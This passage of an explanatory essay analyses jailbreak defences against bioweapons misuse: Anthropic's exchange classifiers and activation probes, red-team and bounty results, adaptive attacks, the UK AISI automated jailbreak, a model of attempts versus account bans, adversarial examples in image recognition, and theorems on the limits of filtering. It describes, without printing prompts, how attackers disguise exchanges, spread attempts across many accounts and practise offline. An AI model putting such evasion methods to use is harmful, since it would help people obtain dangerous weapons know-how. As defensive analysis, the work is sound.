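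Participants found a universal jailbreak in the practical version after about 3,700 hours of combined effort. The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real offender would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. A hostile government, though, could spend far more time and money than the contest's one week and $20,000 prize.

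### Judging the whole exchange

The 2025 system scored prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further testing, attackers could exploit this by disguising an exchange so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone, although the two together plainly were. The disguises made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 per cent on a set of hard science questions in normal use, but 49 per cent under one such attack and 32 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce the model's capability very little.

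Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt that led to it. A coded answer may look harmless by itself but suspicious beside the question that set up the code. This classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so Anthropic next worked on reducing that requirement.

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so fully checking each one is wasteful. The team therefore screened in two stages, as OpenAI does, with a small classifier passing suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing power. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and is never noticed by the user, so engineers can make that stage very sensitive.

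In the final version the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that works on the model's activations. If *a* stands for the activations at one token, the probe's raw score is a weighted sum:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced to write its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

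The probe's errors also tend to differ from those of the separate classifier, so the two work better together than either alone. The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent.

The team compared four designs. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

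| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

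The fortyfold saving in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. The older design uses about 29 times as much computing as the final version. Anthropic says the final version adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent in the first paper to 0.05 per cent in a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of that fall came from retuning, since the older design refused only 0.073 per cent when the team rebuilt it for this comparison. Two of the newer designs refused less than the final one. All these figures are averages over all users' conversations, most of which have nothing to do with pathogens, so a virologist would meet far more refusals than average.

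The evidence on robustness is weaker than 1,736 hours of red teaming suggests, because it rests on so few successful attacks. If the final version and the older design were equally vulnerable per attempt, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that at most one of the 14 high-risk attacks found against the two would be against the final version. The final version is probably harder to break, but the table doesn't prove it.

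In 2026, "no universal jailbreak" meant that no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find, must therefore have worked on six or seven, which makes it broadly useful. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and six out of eight is a majority. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

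### Why moving second helps the attacker

A developer has to install a safeguard before knowing which attacks it will face. Suppose a developer can choose between two filters and attackers know two methods. Filter A stops 99 per cent of attempts by method 1 and 40 per cent of attempts by method 2, and filter B does the reverse. If the developer knew which method was coming, it could pick the right filter and let only 1 per cent through. Because it has to choose first, the attacker can pick the method that the installed filter is worse at stopping and succeed 60 per cent of the time. Running both filters would solve this problem until somebody devised a method that beat both.

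The example also explains how a weak defence can do well in tests. A company that installed filter A and tested it only with method 1 would accurately report an attack success rate of 1 per cent. Customers could learn almost nothing from that figure about an adaptive attack, which is one designed to defeat a known defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attacks, using automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. Image recognition defences had been broken in a similar way for a decade.

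That is damning for the original tests, but it is less informative about bioweapons safeguards. Most of the twelve defences addressed prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not among them. The team also assumed an attacker with plentiful computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so the study is strong evidence that jailbreaks exist but weak evidence about how much effort they take.

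It does give a reason to trust some of Anthropic's results more than others. The fall from 86 to 4.4 per cent came from a fixed set of prompts, some of them designed to get past classifiers but none adapted to how these classifiers responded. The human red teamers could adapt their attacks as they went, and Anthropic had described the system's design to them.

The developer can also update its classifiers after an attack. Less than three weeks after the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. In biology, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution and retrained the classifier by August to let more requests through. Anthropic says the change cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 per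 cent. Each retraining may fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones, making both the attacker's knowledge and the developer's test results out of date.

How much a quick fix helps depends on whether the developer hears about the attack. Amazon's researchers were not trying to hurt anyone, and their findings reached Anthropic. Someone who wanted a weapon would keep a working method secret, and retraining the model later could not take back an answer the attacker had already saved.

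### A model of attempts and bans

Even a low chance of success adds up over many attempts, as noted earlier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and failures go unpunished, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 5,000, this is about 99 per cent.

Now suppose that each failure brings a ban with probability *q*, and let *s* be the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) it fails but the account survives, and the attacker is back at the start. So:

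*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*s*

which gives:

*s* = *p* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.05, the chance of eventual success is about 2 per cent. The classifier is no better than before, but the attacker now gets about 20 attempts on average instead of 5,000. When both probabilities are small, *s* is close to *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*), so it depends on how likely a success is compared with a ban. Halving *p* lowers *s* about as much as doubling *q*.

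The 2 per cent depends on several assumptions that a determined attacker would try to break:

| Situation | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| One account, *p* = 0.001, *q* = 0.05 | 2% |
| 35 accounts in succession | 50% |
| 233 accounts in succession | 99% |
| One account, but failures look innocent, so *q* = 0.001 | 50% |
| One account, but practice elsewhere has raised *p* to 0.05 | 51% |

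Bans lose most of their benefit if attackers can easily open new accounts. The 233 accounts would make about 4,600 attempts between them, which is roughly what an attacker would need for a 99 per cent chance if bans didn't exist. Bans therefore don't change the number of attempts needed, but they force the attacker to spread them over many accounts. That is a nuisance if an account requires only an email address, but if it requires a verified identity, opening 35 accounts would be beyond most people, though perhaps not beyond an intelligence service. The operator of the covert platform that Anthropic banned in the chikungunya case was back within days, so at least some users can replace accounts faster than is assumed in the model.

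Bans for failed attempts offer less protection once a jailbreak is shared. If 1,000 unconnected people each try with one account, about 20 will succeed on average. If one of the 20 publishes a universal method, everyone else's *p* is close to 1 until the developer blocks it, so few of them will fail and be banned. A method shared quietly among a few trusted people could stay useful for much longer.

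Attackers can practise offline, where nobody sees their failed attempts. They can use an open-weight model without risking an account ban, and could also train an imitation of a company's classifier. How far this raises *p* depends on how well success against the substitute carries over to the real system. The probe makes that harder to predict because it reads the internal signals of a model the attacker doesn't have. Companies that keep their classifiers' details secret do so partly to keep *p* low.

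The UK AI Security Institute has shown that an attacker who faces no penalty for failed attempts can defeat a strong classifier. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers in about 660,000 queries, at a cost of around $330. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the same attack got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on 92 to 100 per cent of a small set of harmful biology prompts, with little loss in the model's abilities.

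The institute ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary attacker who lost an account after every 20 queries or so would need about 33,000 accounts to make 660,000 queries. The number would be lower if many queries raised no flag, but still large, and thousands of new accounts behaving alike ought to be noticeable. UK AISI advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because it doubts that improving classifiers that judge one exchange at a time will be enough. The same attack defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added specific countermeasures.

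Skill was a larger obstacle than money. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. That is reassuring about lone novices, but less so about states or about what happens once someone packages the method as a program others can run.

A developer can't make bans work simply by raising *q*, because honest users trigger the classifiers too. At a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, somebody who sends 2,000 harmless messages a year will have one blocked on average. If every block carried a 5 per cent risk of a ban, the developer would ban about one such customer in twenty each year. It has to look instead for repeated blocks or unusually suspicious blocked messages, which a careful attacker will try to avoid.

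### Spam, malware and permanent contests

Other defenders have faced this situation for decades. Email companies filter spam, spammers change their messages, and the companies retrain their filters. Antivirus firms issue updates because criminals keep writing new malware. Neither contest seems likely to end, but email is usable and most computers work on most days. People don't expect a perfect spam filter, and they don't say that email companies have lost control of email because they lack one.

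AI companies have begun to treat jailbreaks in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the Frontier Model Forum's framework for rating cyber jailbreaks as a rough counterpart to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The framework measures capability gain against existing tools, so a jailbreak that scores well above zero today might score zero in two years as those tools improve. An industry that draws up such a scale expects more jailbreaks and wants to know which to fix first. The Forum is still taking comments on the scale and advises against relying on it yet.

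Cryptographers use a stricter standard. As Nasr and colleagues explain, they require a defence to hold against every possible attacker within stated limits of computing power, and one that a cluster of ordinary chips can break in a day falls far short. No safeguard on a language model is known to meet that standard, and the $330 attack shows that the classifier it defeated does not. The same classifier is still impressive when judged as a spam filter would be, since it stops nearly everyone at little cost.

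The right standard for bioweapons depends mostly on how much harm a single success can do. A spam filter that lets through 2 per cent of junk mail leaves its users with a few messages to delete, but if 100 people with the means to build a weapon each have a 2 per cent chance of getting the help they need, an average of two will get it. The damage is also harder to undo, because a company can clean an infected computer or restore its files from a backup but can't take back a method that an attacker has learned.

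Spammers and attackers also have different motives. Spam is profitable only in bulk, so a small extra cost per message can ruin the business. Someone planning one attack needs to succeed only once and may willingly pay for 35 accounts. It helps defenders that such people are much rarer than spammers and still have to do the laboratory work after a successful jailbreak.

An unending contest between attackers and classifiers is weak evidence that the difficulty is purely technical. Nobody knows how to build a filter that would end the contest, and agreement about biological weapons won't produce one. But the contests over spam and malware are unending too. Whether such a contest is tolerable depends on how hard it is for attackers to succeed, and the classifier only partly determines that. It also depends on how fast the developer fixes known holes, how many honest customers it is willing to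 inconvenience, and whether it requires proof of identity to open an account. A company could require that proof with existing technology if it were willing to lose the users who would rather not give it.

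## Adversarial examples in image recognition as a comparison

With bioweapons safeguards, it is hard to separate what engineers can't do from what companies choose not to do. The technical part is easier to isolate in image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it but a person would not. Nobody defends a program that labels a picture of a horse as a frog, and no customer wants that answer. Researchers have tried to prevent such errors for more than a decade, which is why Rando and colleagues used them as a warning about jailbreaks.

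### A formal definition and a small example

CIFAR-10, the standard test set for this problem, contains small colour pictures in ten classes such as horse, frog and ship. A computer stores each picture *x* as 3,072 numbers, which record the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *f* be the classifier and *y* the correct label, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *y*. A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each number. It produces an adversarial example if:

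*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change in the list, so the second condition means that no number may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually set ε at 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. The limit is meant to ensure that the altered picture still shows the same thing.

A very simple classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose that it multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "horse" if the total is above a threshold. A certain picture of a horse scores 0.5 above that threshold. An attacker who knows the weights *w* lowers every number that has a positive weight by ε and raises every number that has a negative one. The score then falls by:

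ε‖*w*‖₁ = (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Here ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The score falls by almost twice the margin, so the classifier no longer labels the image "horse", although each change lowered the score by only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise in a photograph and still fail when somebody chooses the changes deliberately.

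### Ten years of broken defences

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples. They found one for every picture they tried on every network, and got a leading image network to label a series of unrelated pictures as ostriches. In another test, a network correctly identified 51 per cent of handwritten digits even after heavy random noise had made them hard for a person to read. Much smaller, deliberate changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Networks with a different design or different training pictures also misclassified some of the altered pictures, so the weakness wasn't limited to one network.

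The worked example above follows the explanation Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They also found a way to generate adversarial examples with much less computation, which made it practical to add them, correctly labelled, to a network's training. This method, called adversarial training, cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When altered digits still fooled the network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4 per cent.

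Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned adversarial training into a precise mathematical problem:

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)]

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, and the loss *L* measures how wrong the network is. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the allowed change to each picture that makes the loss largest. The developer then chooses the network's parameters θ to minimize the average of these losses. If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no allowed attack can succeed. Developers cannot be sure of finding the worst change in a large network, so they train against the worst one their search finds.

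"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reported that its best CIFAR-10 network labelled 46 per cent of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks tested. The paper was still optimistic, describing secure neural networks as "within reach".

Most of the alternatives did much worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Attackers usually search for a harmful change by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Seven of the nine defences scrambled or hid the gradient but left the errors in place. The team worked around this and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47 per cent accuracy on attacked images.

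Researchers learned from this and began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but it didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had come with such tests, and got past every one using well-known tools. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues blamed careless evaluation, such as reusing an attack designed for an earlier defence. This slightly weakens the history as an example of technical difficulty, since better testing needed only more care. But better tests would have exposed the failures sooner without fixing the defences.

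*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to work on large models.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared RobustBench's 98 entries for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit on pixel changes with ordinary networks. The most robust entry gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures right and 75.28 per cent under attack. The best ordinary network gets 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures right, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all undefended image models to below 10 per cent.

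The best defended network now correctly classifies about 75 per cent of very small pictures under attack, up from 46 per cent in 2017, with only ten possible answers to choose from. More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks to measure how robustness grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data. Their best network reached 73.71 per cent. They estimated that matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time, and that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent regardless of computing power.

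The reason for that ceiling counts against the claim that nobody disputes what the picture shows. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network, and couldn't reliably recognise the original object in 727 of them. Some had become a blur. In others the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, so that a picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to anyone. In such cases the official label was arguably wrong, and the network's answer was counted as an error even though it matched what people saw.

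These cases make up about 7 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network scored 79.49 per cent and people an estimated 96.46 per cent. The human figure is generous, because it comes from very few people and the attacks were aimed at the network, not people. Still, 1,902 of the network's 2,629 failures remained. On average, people labelled more than four in five of those correctly, so doubtful labels can explain only a minority of the failures.

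### What a certificate guarantees

Surviving every known attack doesn't prove that a network would survive the next one. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter its answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain one from almost any classifier. They add random noise to many copies of a picture, run the classifier on each copy, and return the most common answer. If σ is the strength of the noise, *p*_A the probability of the most common answer and *p*_B that of the runner-up, the answer can't change within a radius of:

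*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "horse" and 10 per cent "frog", *R* is about 0.64. At 99 per cent and 1 per cent, it rises to 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced those percentages. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. A change of length *d* lowers the probability of "horse" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d* ÷ σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Every other classifier with the same percentages does at least as well. In practice a computer has to estimate the percentages from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with very high probability, not certainty.

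A certified answer is guaranteed only to stay the same, and may still be wrong. The guarantee also limits a change by its straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), whereas the CIFAR-10 limit applies to each number separately. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, well outside both radii above. With noise of 0.5, the classifier would have to answer "horse" on about 99.97 per cent of the noisy copies for the guarantee to cover a change that large.

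On ImageNet, a test set of larger photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Radius | Pictures certified and correct | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 could alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each, so even the third row covers only fairly modest attacks. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack (*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), because no attack can succeed on a picture with a valid proof. A network's accuracy against a perfect attacker lies somewhere between the two figures.

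### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many tiny effects add up, as in the worked example, because a picture consists of thousands of numbers and networks respond to small changes in roughly straight lines. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the straight-line claim and found that networks' responses bend more in the direction of an attack than in random directions. This is strong evidence against that claim, but the large number of numbers in a picture may still matter. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that the weakness is typical of a standard type of image network.

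Vulnerability to adversarial examples may be avoidable even though it is typical. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, but the theorem they relied on doesn't show how to train such a network.

Another explanation is that networks have too few pictures to learn from. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained one network design on different mixtures of real and computer-generated pictures. Under attack, it scored 56.85 per cent when trained on real pictures alone and 73.77 per cent when 90 per cent of the pictures were generated. The attack was somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, but the difference is large, so a shortage of data probably accounts for much of the low robustness of earlier networks. It can't be the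 whole explanation if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that accuracy levels off even with unlimited data.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples arise because networks learn faint patterns that predict the label but that people can't perceive. Suppose each picture *x* has a label *y* of +1 or −1, and a feature *g* assigns a number to each picture. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *g*(*x*) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network relies on useful features whether or not they are robust, and an attacker can reverse the ones that aren't.

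Their main experiment tested whether the fragile patterns carry real information. They altered pictures imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabelled the pictures with that answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained only on this set still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about cats. In a second experiment, they filtered the fragile patterns out of the training pictures, and ordinary training on the filtered pictures produced a fairly robust network.

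This can't explain every case. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there might be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a particular network. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right about many cases, the instructions were incomplete even here. Developers asked for accurate labels and got them. They didn't say which patterns the network should ignore, because they didn't know the patterns existed. This is a failure of specification among people who agree completely, so neither engineering difficulty nor disagreement about goals describes it very well.

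A last explanation is that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict, so a developer can't maximise both. Bunzel found that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks were on average 12 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary network. They were 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, which suggests that weaker designs account for some of the 12 points. The conflict can also be reduced. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the extra pictures raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77 to 94 per cent while also raising robustness.

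As long as accuracy on ordinary images conflicts to some degree with resistance to attack, somebody has to choose between them. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably take the 99.5 per cent accuracy and ignore attackers, while a maker of driverless cars might not. The two companies want different classifiers even though they agree about what every picture shows.

### What the comparison gets right

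Jailbreaks resemble adversarial examples most closely in how they get past training. Developers train on the inputs they have collected or imagined, and attackers look for others. A score of 99.5 per cent on ordinary pictures did not predict how badly an image classifier would perform under attack, and a near-perfect refusal score on a fixed list of dangerous prompts may be just as poor a predictor of how a model handles jailbreaks.

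Both fields also have a similar record of failed defences. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all twelve of the language-model defences they tested, and they regard jailbreaks as another instance of the problem seen in image recognition. They think evaluation has become worse, because developers of language-model defences often test them on a fixed list of old attacks, a mistake that image researchers had largely stopped making by 2020. Some of the failures in both fields therefore reflect poor testing.

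The third similarity is slow progress. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 measures whether any allowed change to an image fools the network, however hard that change is to find. Slow progress on this measure is therefore good reason to expect that jailbreaks will continue to exist, but it is little evidence of how hard they will be to find. The UK AI Security Institute needed far longer to jailbreak the newer of the two systems it timed, yet a measure like the one used for CIFAR-10 would have recorded both as broken.

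### Where language models are harder to defend

Rando and colleagues pointed out that prompts have no agreed limit like the one on changes to an image. Two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing a word, while adding the single word "not" can reverse a request. Without a set *S* of allowed changes, the developer can't write down the problem that Mądry and colleagues solved approximately, and there is no radius within which to certify robustness. The image limit was always somewhat artificial, since real attackers don't have to respect it, and Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Still, the limit let researchers measure progress.

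A person attempting a jailbreak can also choose where to start. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker must alter a given picture, and about three pictures in four withstand the attack. Suppose a language model were equally robust, so that its refusal of each phrasing of a dangerous request had a 75 per cent chance of withstanding every small alteration. An attacker with ten independent phrasings would then have a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, of getting past at least one refusal. Real phrasings aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the freedom to start again with a new phrasing makes the same level of robustness much less protective.

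Labels are also less reliable for jailbreaks than for images. About 7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures became doubtful under attack because of a flaw in the test that researchers could find and correct. In biology, inspecting a request more carefully often doesn't settle whether a model should answer it.

### Where language models are easier to defend

An image attack usually counts as successful if the network gives any wrong answer, and nine of the ten possible answers on CIFAR-10 are wrong. Athalye and colleagues point out that forcing one particular wrong answer is harder. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a long, specific and correct answer, which is harder still to get.

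Attackers in the image tests also normally know everything about the network, including its parameters. When Mądry and colleagues withheld that knowledge and used attacks prepared on other networks, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46 to 64 per cent. Users of a hosted language model also lack that knowledge, since they can study only its replies.

Text is also harder to search automatically. An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, but there are no intermediate values between two words. Nasr and colleagues report that simple programs break image defences far better than people can, while expert humans routinely beat automated attacks on language models. Good jailbreaks have therefore depended on scarce skill. This may not last, since the UK AI Security Institute has already automated an attack that defeats strong classifiers.

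The largest difference is that the defender in the image tests cannot respond to attacks. The network is fixed, and the attacker can try as often as the computing budget allows without anybody noticing. The provider of a hosted language model can monitor use, retrain the model and ban attackers, which can make the model fairly safe in practice even if it has undiscovered weaknesses. Ten years of research have not made image classifiers that safe without these measures. An open-weight model is more like the image classifier, because attackers have its parameters and nobody can cut off their access.

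## Theorems on the limits of filtering and alignment

Ten years of broken defences suggest that a reliable one is hard to build, but they can't show that it is impossible, because the next attempt might work. A mathematical proof could show this, and it would be the strongest possible evidence for a technical explanation of jailbreaks, since neither a bigger budget nor wider agreement can overturn a theorem. Several research groups have published proofs about language models that seem to settle the question, but each proof depends heavily on its assumptions.

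### Training that makes bad behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a model that has finished its training and has no filter around it. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad source before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that the bad source behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two sources are distinguishable, meaning that a sentence generated by the bad source is on average (geometric mean) at least e^β times as probable under that source as under the good one.

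The proof uses Bayes' rule. A model continues whatever text it receives, so each sentence of the prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing. After *n* sentences typical of the bad source, the odds in its favour have grown by a factor of about e^(β*n*). Unless α is exactly zero, a long enough prompt will make the bad source dominate. The number of sentences that suffices is:

*n* = (1 ÷ β) × (ln(1 ÷ α) + ln(1 ÷ ε) + ln 4)

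Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad source's. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01, six sentences from the attacker are enough. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs seven. Generating 100 replies and showing the user only the best behaved also adds one sentence. Refusals help more, because each refusal in a conversation is text typical of the good source, and the attacker has to write more to outweigh it.

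The values of α and β in this example lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it. But the proof takes its prompt from the bad source, which an outsider can't sample. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead trained a copy of the model to behave badly and used the copy's text as the prompt, which made the original behave badly within a few sentences. They tested traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and scored only the next sentence, so their results don't show whether a full answer would be accurate.

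Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that ordinary safety training can't reduce α to zero, because it makes some outputs less likely without making any impossible. They also put filters with limited budgets around several models. Harmful output fell as the budgets grew, but levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining output they counted as harmful may have been harmless replies that contained a suspicious word.

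*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a network's parameters can exactly meet two different requirements, one for harmful prompts and one for benign prompts. The proof assumes that the network computes an analytic function, which is a very smooth kind of function. Two analytic functions that agree throughout one small region agree everywhere. The theorem doesn't rule out meeting both requirements approximately. For example, no polynomial equals 0 throughout one interval and 1 throughout another, but a polynomial can come as close as anyone likes to doing both.

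### Censoring what a model writes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and inspect its replies. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a censor that judges replies by their meaning can't be perfect, starting with replies that contain computer programs. Suppose the censor must block every program that would ever delete a file and allow all others. For any program X, one can write a new program that simulates X and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if X eventually stops, so a perfect censor could determine for every program whether it stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

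Glukhov and colleagues accept that this theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose replies have a maximum length. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can write any finite text, a perfect guard exists only when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Without such an algorithm, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible replies, so a perfect guard exists in principle as a very long list, though there may be no general method for compiling it.

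A guardrail can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Suppose a finite set of texts covers 99.9 per cent of what a model writes. A guardrail could allow the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden text through and would seldom block a permitted one. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) derives limits on guardrails from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but a proof that every guardrail fails somewhere doesn't show how often it fails.

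Undecidability also has little relevance to weapons instructions written for people. Amer and colleagues extend their result to harmful instructions only for an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, which no laboratory worker can do. They also show that perfect enforcement is possible when a rule names specific actions and a monitor can see and stop each one, such as an AI agent's attempt to place an order.

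Glukhov and colleagues have another proof that does cover replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its reply in any code the user specifies, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the reader can decode it. A censor that sees only the reply, and doesn't know which codes the reader has, must permit everything or nothing. This is because for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The reader might have that code, so the censor can't rule out that the permitted text is an encoded version of the forbidden one.

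This proves too much, because by the same reasoning no newspaper could print a weather forecast, since two spies might have agreed on a secret meaning for "rain". The model also has to learn the code from somebody, usually in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover a censor that reads the prompt and the reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

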